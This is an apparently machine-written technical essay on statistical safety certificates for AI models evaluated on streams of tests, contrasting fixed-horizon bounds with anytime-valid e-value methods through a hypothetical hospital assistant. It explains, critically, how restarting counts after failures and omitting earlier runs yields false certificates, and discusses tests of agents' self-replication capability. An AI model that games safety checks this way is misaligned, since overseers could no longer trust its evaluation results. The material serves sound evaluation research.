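# Safety certificates on streaming evaluations: fixed-horizon guarantees, anytime-valid guarantees, and when a single epoch suffices

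## What a safety certificate on a stream of tests claims

A statistical safety certificate states that a model's failure rate is below a given limit. Evaluators issue it based on test results, using a procedure with a known bound on the chance of certifying wrongly. In the simplest case, an evaluator runs a finished model on a few hundred test cases, counts the failures and applies a textbook formula. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, keeps one simplification from this case. The model is fixed before anyone draws the test cases, so there is only one failure rate to estimate.

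For many systems in use, results arrive one by one for months, people check the running tally whenever they like, and developers keep changing the model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed language model as a process in which each step depends on earlier ones. Users adapt their prompts to previous replies, the documents that the model draws on change, and updates shift its behaviour.

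Statisticians offer two kinds of guarantee for tests on such a system. A fixed-horizon guarantee holds at one sample size, chosen before the data come in. An anytime-valid guarantee holds at every sample size at once, so the evaluator can check the results and stop at any time. Neither guarantee covers how long a certificate stays true after the model changes.

### A hospital with a 5% limit

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) builds its method around an imagined regional hospital. The hospital hosts a medical language model, fine-tuned on its own case library, to answer clinical questions. Every week it updates the model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. An automatic check flags answers with wrong dosages, contraindications or bad guideline citations. The hospital's contract caps flagged answers at 5% of all the answers it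 releases, and the cap applies continuously.

Data rules forbid the hospital to pool its results with those of other hospitals. It can't wait for a quarterly average, because a cluster of failures in the first weeks already breaches the contract. Privacy law, response time and fit to the domain rule out using a large commercial model instead. The 5% limit is also hard for a small specialist model to meet. On the benchmarks Khosravi and Huo used, such models failed the check on 5 to 34% of questions. Their method therefore lets the assistant withhold low-confidence answers and counts failures only among the released ones (the selective failure rate).

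The hospital can't simply block every answer that the check flags, because in Khosravi and Huo's algorithm the release decision comes before the verdict. That order is a little odd for a rule-based check that runs in an instant. It makes more sense when the verdict comes late, for example from a human reviewer or a reference answer that arrives afterwards, though the statistics are the same in both cases.

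The *stream* is the sequence of test cases as they arrive. A *round* consists of a case, the model's answer and the *verifier*'s verdict on that answer. The verifier at the hospital is a set of rules, but elsewhere it might be a person or another model. A failure means only that the verifier marked the answer as failed. Suppose the assistant recommends the right dose of a drug, with a valid citation, for a disease that the patient doesn't have. If the rules cover only dosages, contraindications and citations, the answer may well pass, and more rounds would not reveal the mistake. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee holds with respect to the verifier and that other harms need other safeguards.

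Every certificate depends on two small numbers that people often confuse. The *failure budget*, α, is the highest failure rate allowed, here 5%. The *error level*, δ, is the highest allowed probability of issuing a false certificate. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026), which certifies how wide a safety margin a robot's controller needs, makes the same distinction. Its α defines what counts as an insufficient margin, and its δ bounds the probability of ever certifying one. If the hospital lowers α from 5% to 1%, it makes a stronger claim about its model, whereas lowering δ by the same amount leaves the claim unchanged but requires more evidence for it.

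The letters vary between papers. *CELEUS* uses α for the error level, as most statistics textbooks do. Since 5% is a common choice for both quantities, "α = 0.05" in an abstract can mean either, and readers need the paper's definitions to tell which.

The phrase "the failure rate" needs care too. Suppose the assistant fails on 3% of questions in its first week and on 7% after the Monday update. With equal traffic the average over the two weeks is 5%, which describes neither version. The usable notion is the *conditional failure rate*, the probability that the next answer fails given everything seen before it:

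p_t = P(answer t fails | F_{t−1})

F_{t−1} is the record of everything known before round t. Mathematicians call this growing record a filtration. The rate p_t may differ in every round because the record includes every update to the model so far. Nobody observes p_t directly, since each round yields only a single pass or fail. When p_t changes, a certificate has to specify which of these rates it is about.

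Lastly, a quantity is *predictable* if its value is fixed before the current round's verdict is known. Next month's model counts as predictable, even if nobody can foresee it today, as long as its weights are fixed before it answers the hospital's test question. Khosravi and Huo require both the model and the confidence score to be predictable, so the verdict of round t may influence them only from round t + 1 onwards. The weight that the test gives to each result must also be predictable. An engineer who sees a failure and then excludes the question as "out of scope" violates this requirement. She may exclude such questions only by a rule that she applies before she sees the verdict.

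Under this requirement, the hospital can still retrain on its own failures, change the confidence score and react to bad weeks. Older methods that treat all cases as interchangeable draws do not allow this. The requirement does rule out using a round's outcome to make choices for that same round.

### What kind of probability δ is

Suppose the hospital obtains a certificate at δ = 5%. The error level describes how often the procedure would certify an assistant that is over its budget. It doesn't imply that the certified assistant has a 5% chance of being over its budget.

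Even with the same procedure and the same δ, the chance that a certified model is unsafe depends on how common unsafe models were to begin with. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each test one model with the same procedure at δ = 5%, and the procedure certifies 80% of the safe models. If 100 of the 1,000 models are unsafe, the procedure wrongly certifies at most about 5 of them and correctly certifies 720 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of the certified models are unsafe. If 900 are unsafe, there may be 45 false certificates and 80 correct ones, in which case more than a third of the certified models are unsafe. One hospital's test results don't show how common unsafe models are, so the hospital can't calculate this chance from those results alone.

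Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the corresponding mistake of applying a confidence procedure's success rate to a particular interval it has produced. Their simplest counterexample is an interval for an unknown mean, computed from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the interval is the whole number line; otherwise it is empty. Before the data come in, the interval has a 50% chance of containing the mean. Afterwards, everyone knows whether it does, so the 50% is useless. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, had himself asked whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed, and his answer was "obviously in the negative".

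A low error level alone doesn't make a certification procedure useful. A procedure that ignores the test results and certifies one model in twenty at random has an error level of 5%, but its certificates carry no information about which models are safe. A procedure that never certifies anything has an error level of zero. So besides a low δ, the hospital should ask for a procedure that certifies safe models much more often than unsafe ones, and does so using less than a year's worth of questions.

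The misreading is common even among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors in every group, from students to methodology teachers. In one study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered correctly both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. The surveys differ considerably and the reviewers judged some questions badly worded, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight. It is still hard to doubt that the misreading is common, and a hospital board is unlikely to do better than the epidemiologists.

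Khosravi and Huo's theorems guarantee anytime validity with high probability, so their description of it as holding "on every realized stream" is too strong if taken literally. The procedure certifies falsely on a small share of possible streams, and the hospital may be unable to tell from its record that its own stream is one of them. Khosravi and Huo rightly stress that the hospital can't excuse a breach by pointing to good results elsewhere. The failure rate that counts is that of this hospital's stream, even though δ describes how the procedure would behave over many streams that might have occurred.

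Lytsy and colleagues note that long-run error rates of this type also assume there are no systematic errors. The error level accounts for chance in which questions came up, but not for a bug in the verifier or failures missing from the log.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

The horizon in a "fixed-horizon guarantee" is a number of observations. An evaluator who decides in advance to judge the assistant after 1,000 answers has a horizon of 1,000, whether the answers arrive in a day or a year.

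Control engineers also speak of safety certificates, and they use "horizon" to mean the length of time a system must stay safe. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, work with the probability that a system's state stays inside a safe region throughout a horizon of length T. In this literature, a certificate is usually a mathematical condition on the system's motion rather than a report on tests.

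The two horizons vary independently. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses a finite batch of samples to certify that a system will stay in its safe region forever with probability at least 1 − ε. The certificate holds with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the batch. The control horizon is infinite, while the number of observations is fixed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers the reverse case, in which the system runs for a limited time set in advance, but the statistical test can be read after any step and remains valid.

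The claims also differ in strength. An engineer who certifies that a drone will stay clear of the shelves for an hour promises that, except with a small probability, it will not collide at all. The hospital promises only a low rate of flagged answers. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one flagged answer among twenty is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the hospital should expect flagged answers regularly even when its certificate is valid.

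### Two meanings of "epoch"

Khosravi and Huo's test keeps a running score of the evidence for each possible release threshold, the cut-off on the confidence score that determines which answers go out. They use "epoch" to mean a stretch of the stream during which these evidence scores accumulate without a reset, whereas in machine learning it normally means one pass through a dataset. When a new epoch begins, all evidence scores return to their starting value, and the hospital loses its certificates and has to earn them again.

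Their paper contains both ideas but uses the word only for the resets. For the experiments with live updates, they recorded up to 4,000 rounds per model, then made the streams five times longer by replaying those rounds in shuffled order. They call these replays "passes".

"Single-epoch sufficiency" is their name for a result about resets. If the failure rate near the cut-off never rises from one round to the next (they call this exact stability), one epoch is enough, and the hospital never has to restart the test or withdraw a certificate. The result does not establish that one pass over fresh data is enough. A case is *fresh* if its verdict has not influenced the model, the confidence score or the test before the case is counted. Whether one pass over fresh data is enough depends on how many cases there are and how far the model's failure rate is below the budget.

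Neither claim implies the other. A hospital could accumulate evidence for a whole year without a reset while repeatedly testing its assistant on the same 1,000 questions and retraining it on the verdicts between tests. It would have a single epoch but stale data, and its certificates might be worthless even if the model never got worse. Another hospital could reset its scores every month and use each patient question exactly once. It would have fresh data and sound evidence in each of its twelve epochs a year, but it would have to start accumulating evidence from nothing every month.

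Before relying on a certificate, the hospital has to know when it may look at the running results and act on them. It also has to know how long the certificate stays true of a model that changes every week.

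## Fixed-horizon guarantees and what repeated looking does to them

Before its assistant goes live, the hospital could freeze one version, draw n questions at random from the kind it expects to receive, and count the failures, K. For simplicity, let the assistant release every answer for now. Each answer then fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The hospital needs a rule that turns K into a decision to certify or not. The rule has a fixed-horizon guarantee at error level δ if

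P(the hospital certifies) ≤ δ whenever the true failure rate p is α or higher,

provided that the hospital chose n before it saw any results. The probability is over the draw of the n questions.

### The exact binomial bound

Clopper and Pearson published the standard rule of this kind in 1934. If the failure rate is p, the chance of k or fewer failures in n cases is

F(k; p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k.

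This chance falls as p rises, because a worse model is less likely to produce so few failures. After k failures, the hospital can therefore rule out every p for which F(k; p) is below δ. The largest remaining p is the upper bound U(k), and the hospital certifies if U(K) is below α.

The bound falls below the true rate p with probability less than δ. To show this, let k* be the largest count for which F(k*; p) is below δ. The bound falls below p only when the hospital sees k* failures or fewer, which has probability F(k*; p).

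Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, invert tail probabilities in the same way for more general measures of error. When each result is either a pass or a fail, they recommend the exact binomial bound, which can require far fewer test cases than cruder formulas. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the observed failure rate. With α = δ = 5%, a model with no observed failures would need 600 cases to be certified using this bound.

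The exact bound requires only 59 passes without a failure. With no failures, F(0; p) is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the hospital needs the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. That n is 59, since 0.95^58 is about 0.0510 and 0.95^59 is about 0.0485.

A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 cases, and a plan that tolerates two needs 124. The hospital has to choose between them in advance. If it runs 59 cases, sees one failure and extends the test to 93 as though that had been the plan, a model that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of getting a certificate.

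The 59-case test also often rejects good models. A model that fails 3% of the time, well within the budget, has only about a 17% chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure. With 1,000 cases, the hospital can allow up to 38 failures, and the same model has about a 94% chance of being certified. A team that picks the shorter test will often see an acceptable model fail and be tempted to run the test again.

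### Restarting the count after a failure

Suppose a team's model fails exactly 5% of the time, so a certificate would be false. The team tests one case at a time. After each failure, it finds a reason to disregard that run of cases, resets the count to zero and continues. It certifies the model the first time it sees 59 consecutive passes.

Each attempt has a 4.85% chance of reaching 59 passes, so the team needs 1/0.0485, or about 20.6, attempts on average. An attempt ends at its first failure or its 59th pass, so its average length is (1 − 0.95^59)/0.05, or about 19 tests. Multiplying the two gives an average of about 392 tests until the false certificate. The chance that the team still has no certificate after m attempts is 0.9515^m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, so if the team keeps going it will eventually certify with probability 1. The chance that it has certified by the thousandth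 test is about 94%.

Even a model that fails 10% of the time, twice the budget, earns its certificate after about 5,000 tests on average. The team can leave the earlier attempts out of its write-up without stating anything false about the final run, because that run did consist of 59 consecutive cases without a failure and the formula for 59 cases is correct.

The figures above still hold if the team repairs the model after each failure but the repairs do nothing. The old results may no longer apply to a repaired model, but each new version has its own 4.85% chance of a false certificate, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of versions.

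### Repeated tests on a growing sample

A more respectable habit is to keep every result, recompute the test as the sample grows, and stop when it comes out favourably. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) worked out what this does to tests at a nominal 5% level when there is no real effect. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter on interim testing, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 14.2% after 5 equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 19% for 10 looks and 100% for infinitely many.

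These figures are for a normally distributed outcome, though Pocock notes that other outcomes behave similarly. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated pass-or-fail data with a true rate of 50% and ran a two-sided test of that rate after every observation. At the nominal 5% level, about 26% of the simulated series had produced a false rejection by 150 observations.

The error rate grows more slowly than it would with separate tests, because each look reuses most of the data from the one before. Spacing the looks further apart reduces this overlap and raises the error rate. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) give the example of looks after 10 and 10,000 observations. The first 10 observations are a tiny share of the 10,000, so the two tests are almost independent and the error rate is close to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, compared with 8.3% for two evenly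 spaced looks. For ten looks, the worst case is 40%.

When each test uses a separate batch, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a tool for monitoring AI systems, gives this chance after t tests as 1 − (1 − α)^t, where α is the error level of each test. If the hospital ran a new fixed-horizon test on fresh questions every week, each with a 5% chance of error, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false certificate within a year.

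Investigators look at interim results even when their plans don't provide for it. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials from the early 1970s. In 34 of them the investigators had set the number of patients in advance, yet 33 had examined the results along the way. Of the 38 trials whose investigators answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Group sequential designs correct for a planned number of looks by using a stricter significance level for each test, about 1% for ten looks.

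### The law of the iterated logarithm

A wider margin might seem to solve the problem for good. The hospital could certify only when the observed failure rate is three standard errors below the budget, or four, and then look as often as it likes. For a model whose failure rate is exactly at the budget, any such fixed number only postpones the false certificate. Write Z_n for the distance between the observed failure rate after n cases and the true rate, measured in standard errors. The law of the iterated logarithm states that, with probability 1,

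lim sup Z_n / √(2 log log n) = 1 as n → ∞.

The largest excursions of Z_n in both directions therefore grow without limit, at the rate √(2 log log n). A margin set at any fixed multiple of the standard error becomes too narrow, so a hospital that checks the results after every case will eventually issue a false certificate.

Intuitively, the double logarithm appears because Z_n takes only about log n nearly independent values by time n. If we look at the data after 100 cases, then 10,000, then a million, each sample consists almost entirely of cases that were not in the previous one, so each Z_n is close to a fresh draw from a normal distribution. The largest of m normal draws is about √(2 log m), and putting m = log n gives √(2 log log n). With infinitely many such draws, one of them is bound to exceed any limit fixed in advance.

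Researchers who are free to choose when to stop can reach any level of significance under a true null hypothesis if they are willing to keep sampling. The statistician I. J. Good had been making this point to colleagues since 1950, according to Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013).

He may have to wait a very long time, though. The expression √(2 log log n) reaches 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% limit, at n of about 900, but it doesn't reach 3 until n is around 10^39. It describes the outer edge of the fluctuations and doesn't predict the first crossing, which may come much earlier. Still, no team can be expected to wait long enough to be certain of crossing a wide band. The practical damage with ordinary 5% tests comes in the first few hundred looks.

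The certainty also depends on the model's true failure rate being exactly equal to the budget. If the true rate is 10%, the average over the whole record settles near 10%, and false certificates can come only from lucky early stretches. Peeking at the full record therefore limits false certificates in a way that restarting does not, because a team that restarts discards the failures that would have counted against the model.

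### Calibrating a release threshold once

If the assistant withholds low-confidence answers, the hospital also has to choose the release threshold from data. Several methods do this with one calibration set, a batch of cases that have known verdicts and were not used in training. They then keep the threshold fixed and attach a guarantee to it.

Bates and colleagues' method computes an upper confidence bound on the failure rate (more generally, the *risk*, or average loss) at every setting. It then picks the most permissive setting for which that bound, and the bound at every more cautious setting, is below α. The result satisfies

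P(risk at the chosen setting ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. It may look as though testing many settings should require a correction. None is needed if the risk can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. There is then a borderline setting at which the risk is exactly α, and the method can choose an unsafe setting only if the bound at that one borderline setting is too low. That happens with probability at most δ.

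A stricter release threshold can raise the failure rate among released answers if the assistant is most confident about some of its worst answers. The method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) works even when this happens. For each threshold, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, then corrects for the number of tests, for example by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 15 thresholds and α = δ = 5%, a threshold with no failures needs 112 released answers to pass, instead of the 59 it would need if it were the only threshold tested.

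They also offer fixed sequence testing, which tests each threshold at the full level δ instead of dividing δ among them. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from the most cautious to the most permissive, then tests them in turn and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. A false certificate requires a mistake at the first unsafe threshold in the order, so the overall error stays within δ. The user may then pick any certified threshold, even using the same data to choose.

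Conformal risk control has a weaker guarantee that is easy to mistake for the others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive setting that satisfies

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

when no single loss can exceed 1. In effect they add one imaginary failure to the record, as a stand-in for the next case, whose verdict nobody knows yet. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is then at most α.

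The guarantee's expectation is over both the calibration set and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often a calibration set leads to a bad setting. With α = 5%, a setting with no failures in 19 cases qualifies, because (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) is 5%. A setting with a true failure rate of 10% has no failures in 19 cases about 13.5% of the time.

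In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues marked polyps in medical images and limited the expected share of missed pixels to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly symmetric, nearly half of the splits were above 10%. Part of that spread is noise from the 781 checking images, but with an average so close to the limit, a hospital that calibrates only once could easily exceed it.

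The theorem also requires that each case's loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to algorithms whose choice is stable when one case is left out. The hospital can satisfy the original condition by counting a loss whenever the assistant releases a failing answer. But this loss measures failures as a share of all questions rather than of released answers. If the assistant releases half of its answers and 8% of those fail, the average loss is 4%, although the selective failure rate, 8%, exceeds the 5% limit.

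All of these methods assume that calibration cases resemble future ones. The first two assume independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control needs only *exchangeable* cases, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as cases whose joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this assumption may fail in practice, and at the hospital it fails every week. If an update raises the failure rate from 3% to 7%, the order of the cases matters, and a threshold calibrated before the update has no guarantee after it. Khosravi and Huo therefore classify all three as fixed-horizon methods that lose validity or stop releasing answers on such streams. Recalibrating every week would provide current data, but each calibration would add its own chance of error.

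### Failure-free runs of agents

In tests for dangerous capabilities, success is the bad outcome, and evaluators often have to interpret a "clean sheet", a record with no successes. To test whether an AI agent can set up its own infrastructure, for example, they might divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a clean sheet implies about a campaign in which the agent makes many attempts.

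The answer depends heavily on what a failed attempt costs the agent. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of successes through all k milestones. Within B attempts such a run can end in only B − k + 1 places, so

P(the agent completes the task) ≤ (B − k + 1) · p₁p₂⋯p_k,

where p_i is the chance of success at milestone i. If the agent keeps its progress, a failure costs it only the attempt, and the risk grows much faster with B.

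Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published record with four milestones and ten failed runs at each. They want a completion probability of at most 1%, at an error level of 2.5%. If all four success rates were 8.8%, the probability of 40 failed runs would be 2.5%. Equal rates are also the worst case for the product of the four rates, which is then about 1 in 16,600. The record therefore supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, or 185 by a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the limit for only 10 attempts.

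The gap widens as the campaign grows. To certify a completion probability of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed runs with full resets and about 16 million when progress is kept. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the tolerated risk becomes small, no valid evaluator can do substantially better than their certificates. They also prove that the best evaluators must test each milestone equally often within any stretch that the agent is still unlikely to complete within its budget.

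The evaluator must choose the milestones, the number of runs and the acceptance rule before seeing any responses. The team that restarted its count after every failure broke this condition. A rule that is changed later, or that also allows certification after a success, needs its own calibration.

The certificates also depend on an untested assumption that, at every point in a real campaign and whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success is no higher than in the tests from prepared states. It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose a hidden factor, present in 9% of campaigns, lets the agent succeed at every step, and the agent fails without it. Tests in fresh campaigns would show a 9% success rate at each of two milestones, and multiplying gives 0.81%, but the agent would complete both in 9% of campaigns. Ten failed runs at a single milestone exclude only success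 rates above 31%, so nearly all the strength of the certificate comes from multiplying across milestones. I would trust the figure of 169 attempts only as far as there is separate evidence against such shared causes.

### When a fixed horizon is the right choice

A fixed-horizon guarantee, such as the exact binomial bound, suits a test with one model, one batch of cases and one decision. An evaluator who runs a frozen model on 1,000 questions overnight and reads the result in the morning doesn't need a guarantee that holds at question 412. If experts have to grade each answer by hand, she also has good reason to avoid grading extra answers to allow for interim looks she doesn't intend to take.

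Before the test starts, she should write down the number of cases, the number of failures she will tolerate and the rule for excluding a case. She may still stop early without a certificate, since doing so can't produce a false one. In the 59-case test, a single failure rules out a certificate, so she can stop there. If she wants another attempt, she has to include it in the plan and divide the error level between the attempts.

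The hospital could reasonably use such a test to decide whether to launch the first version of its assistant. The same certificate would not be valid for monitoring the contract after launch, because staff will check the tally every week and the model will change between checks.

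## Anytime-valid guarantees and how they are built

To monitor the contract after launch, the hospital needs a rule whose error level covers all of its checks together. The two kinds of guarantee use almost the same words in a different order. If the hospital reapplies a fixed-horizon rule at every sample size, it can claim that

for every n, P(no false certificate at n) ≥ 1 − δ.

With an anytime-valid rule it can claim that

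P(for every n, no false certificate at n) ≥ 1 − δ.

Under the first statement, each sample size n has its own small set of streams that produce a false certificate, and these sets can differ from one n to the next. A hospital that checks repeatedly can get a false certificate from a stream in any of these sets, which is why its weekly tests had a 93% chance of at least one false certificate in a year. Under the second statement, the streams on which the rule ever issues a false certificate, at any sample size, have total probability at most δ.

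The second statement also covers any way of choosing when to look. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) prove in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that it is equivalent to limiting the chance of an error to δ at every *stopping time*, a moment that the hospital picks using only the data so far. A limit at stopping times is enough because the time of the first false certificate is mathematically a stopping time, even though nobody could stop then in practice without knowing which certificates are false. The chance of an error at that time is the chance of ever making one. The equivalence extends to times picked in hindsight, so in December an auditor can ask what the hospital was entitled to claim in March.

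### A bet against an unsafe model

The usual way to build such a rule is to treat the test as a series of bets. The hospital wants to reject the hypothesis that its assistant is unsafe in every round, meaning p_t ≥ α for all t. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the answers will pass, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly α. With α = 5%, it wins 1 for every 19 staked if the answer passes and loses the stake if it fails.

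Before each round, the hospital chooses a number λ_t between 0 and 1/(1 − α), and stakes a fraction λ_t(1 − α) of its wealth. A pass multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ_t α. A failure multiplies it by 1 − λ_t(1 − α), which the upper limit on λ_t keeps from going below zero. Given everything known before the round, the expected multiplier is

(1 − p_t)(1 + λ_t α) + p_t(1 − λ_t(1 − α)) = 1 + λ_t(α − p_t).

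If p_t is α or higher, this is at most 1, whatever the stake. The wealth is then a *supermartingale*, a process whose expected next value is never above its current value. If the two are always equal, the process is also a *martingale*. Since the wealth starts at 1 and no round can raise its expectation, its expected value after n rounds is at most 1. The same holds at any stopping time, which makes the wealth an *e-process*, a running score of evidence against the hypothesis.

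The calculation assumes that λ_t is predictable, because anyone who could cancel the stake after seeing a failure would have only winning bets. The rounds need not be independent, and the rate p_t can change. The hospital can update its assistant every Monday and carry its wealth over, because each multiplier depends only on the failure rate in its own round.

### Ville's inequality

If the assistant is unsafe in every round, the hospital is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality gives the exact limit:

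P(W_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ,

where W_n is the wealth after n rounds. To prove it, let the hospital stop betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/δ, by setting λ to zero from then on. This is a predictable choice like any other, so its expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1. If the wealth has reached 1/δ by round n, it is still at least 1/δ, and otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

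1 ≥ E[W_n] ≥ (1/δ) · P(the wealth reaches 1/δ by round n),

and the probability on the right is at most δ for every n. As n grows, this probability rises towards the chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so that chance is at most δ too.

With δ = 5%, the hospital can check its wealth after every answer and issue a certificate when it reaches 20. Reaching 20 is evidence against the claim that the rate was at or above the budget in every round. If the rate changes over time, this supports only the conclusion that it was below the budget in at least one round.

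Ramdas and colleagues also state a conditional version of the inequality. If the wealth is currently w, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most wδ. A hospital whose wealth has fallen to 0.1 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of a false certificate from then on. If it reset its wealth to 1, the limit would go back up to 5%. Restarting would break the guarantee, as it did for the 59-case test, so the hospital has to carry its losses forward.

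### Choosing the stake

The largest allowed bet stakes the entire wealth. With α = 5%, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, or about 1.053, so after n passes without a failure it is 0.95^−n. It reaches 20 after 59 passes, the same number the exact fixed-horizon test requires. But a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

If the hospital stakes half its wealth each time, a pass multiplies it by about 1.026 and a failure halves it. With no failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 116 passes. Each failure takes about 27 more passes to make up for, so with one failure the hospital needs 143 passes.

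It can also divide its initial wealth between the two strategies. The sum of two e-processes that start at one half each is an e-process that starts at 1, so the guarantee still holds. With this split, the hospital gets its certificate after 69 clean passes. If a failure occurs before then, the first strategy loses all its wealth, and the second needs 169 passes in total to reach 20 on its own. Such mixtures are useful when nobody knows in advance how good the model is.

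If a model fails at a constant rate p below the budget α, staking a fraction 1 − p/α of the wealth maximizes the average growth of log wealth. A pass then multiplies the wealth by (1 − p)/(1 − α), and a failure multiplies it by p/α. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the verdict at failure rate p divided by its probability at rate α. With a 5% budget, the best stake is half the wealth for a model that fails 2.5% of the time and all of it for a model that never fails.

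A badly chosen stake can't make false certificates more likely, but it can prevent the hospital from certifying a model that meets its failure budget. If the hospital stakes half the wealth on each bet, the wealth grows in the long run only if the failure rate is below about 3.6%. A model that fails 4% of the time is within its 5% budget, but the wealth would tend to shrink, and the hospital may well never be able to certify it. Staking a fifth of the wealth would work better for this model.

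The 3.6% figure is also why the law of the iterated logarithm does not undermine the guarantee here. With half stakes, the wealth reaches 20 only when the number of failures is at most about 0.0361n − 4.2. For a model that fails exactly 5% of the time, the observed failure rate would have to be at least about 1.4 percentage points too low. The standard error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so that gap, measured in standard errors, grows as √n, much faster than the √(2 log log n) fluctuations the law describes.

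Hospital staff can report 1 divided by the highest wealth reached so far as a p-value, which is valid at every moment by Ville's inequality. The peak itself is not an e-process, because its expected value can be infinite. Suppose the hospital bets all its wealth on the model passing each time, and the model fails exactly 5% of the time. If the first failure comes right after n passes, the peak is 0.95^−n. This happens with probability 0.05 · 0.95^n, so each n contributes 0.05 to the expected peak, and the sum over all n is infinite.

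### Stakes that adapt to the record

Since λ_t only has to be predictable, the hospital can adjust it as results come in. Khosravi and Huo set λ_t separately for each release threshold, using the average result so far. A threshold's wealth doesn't change on answers that the threshold would withhold. With 15 thresholds and some of the error level reserved for possible resets, a certificate requires wealth of about 493 instead of 20.

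The rule caps the stake at half the wealth. With a 5% budget, the stake never reaches this cap, because even a perfect record leads to a stake of only about 5% of the wealth. The rule is valid but very cautious for a good model.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use outside information to choose bet sizes when estimating a robot's average performance from a few expensive physical runs. Before each run, a set of simulators supplies a predicted mean and variance, which determine the bet. As real results arrive, the method gives more weight to the simulators that predicted them well. Chen and Weng prove that the guarantee holds even if every simulator is wrong, because the proof requires only that they place each bet before seeing the outcome. Poor simulators slow the growth of wealth and widen the interval. The hospital could use last year's results or an engineer's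 hunch in the same way.

### From bets to confidence sequences

A certificate at 5% answers one yes-or-no question. The hospital may also want a running estimate of the failure rate that stays valid however often people look at it. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a *confidence sequence* as a sequence of sets C_1, C_2, … with

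P(C_n contains its target for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct one by running a separate bet against every candidate value m. If W_n(m) is the wealth from betting against m, the set after n cases is

C_n = {m : W_n(m) < 1/δ}.

When the failure rate is constant, one of the candidates is the true rate. The bet against it is fair, so by Ville's inequality its wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate stays in every set. Bets against wrong candidates can gain wealth, and the sets shrink as those candidates drop out. The infinite number of bets requires no correction, because only the bet against the true rate can cause an error. In practice, a computer tests a fine grid of candidates or searches for the endpoints.

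Suppose the hospital bets half its wealth against each candidate failure rate and sees 20 failures in 1,000 cases. Against a candidate m, each of the 980 passes multiplies the wealth by (1 − m/2)/(1 − m), and each failure halves it. The wealth is at least 20 for every m above about 3.4%, so the hospital can report 3.4% as its upper limit. To get a lower limit as well, it has to bet on failures too.

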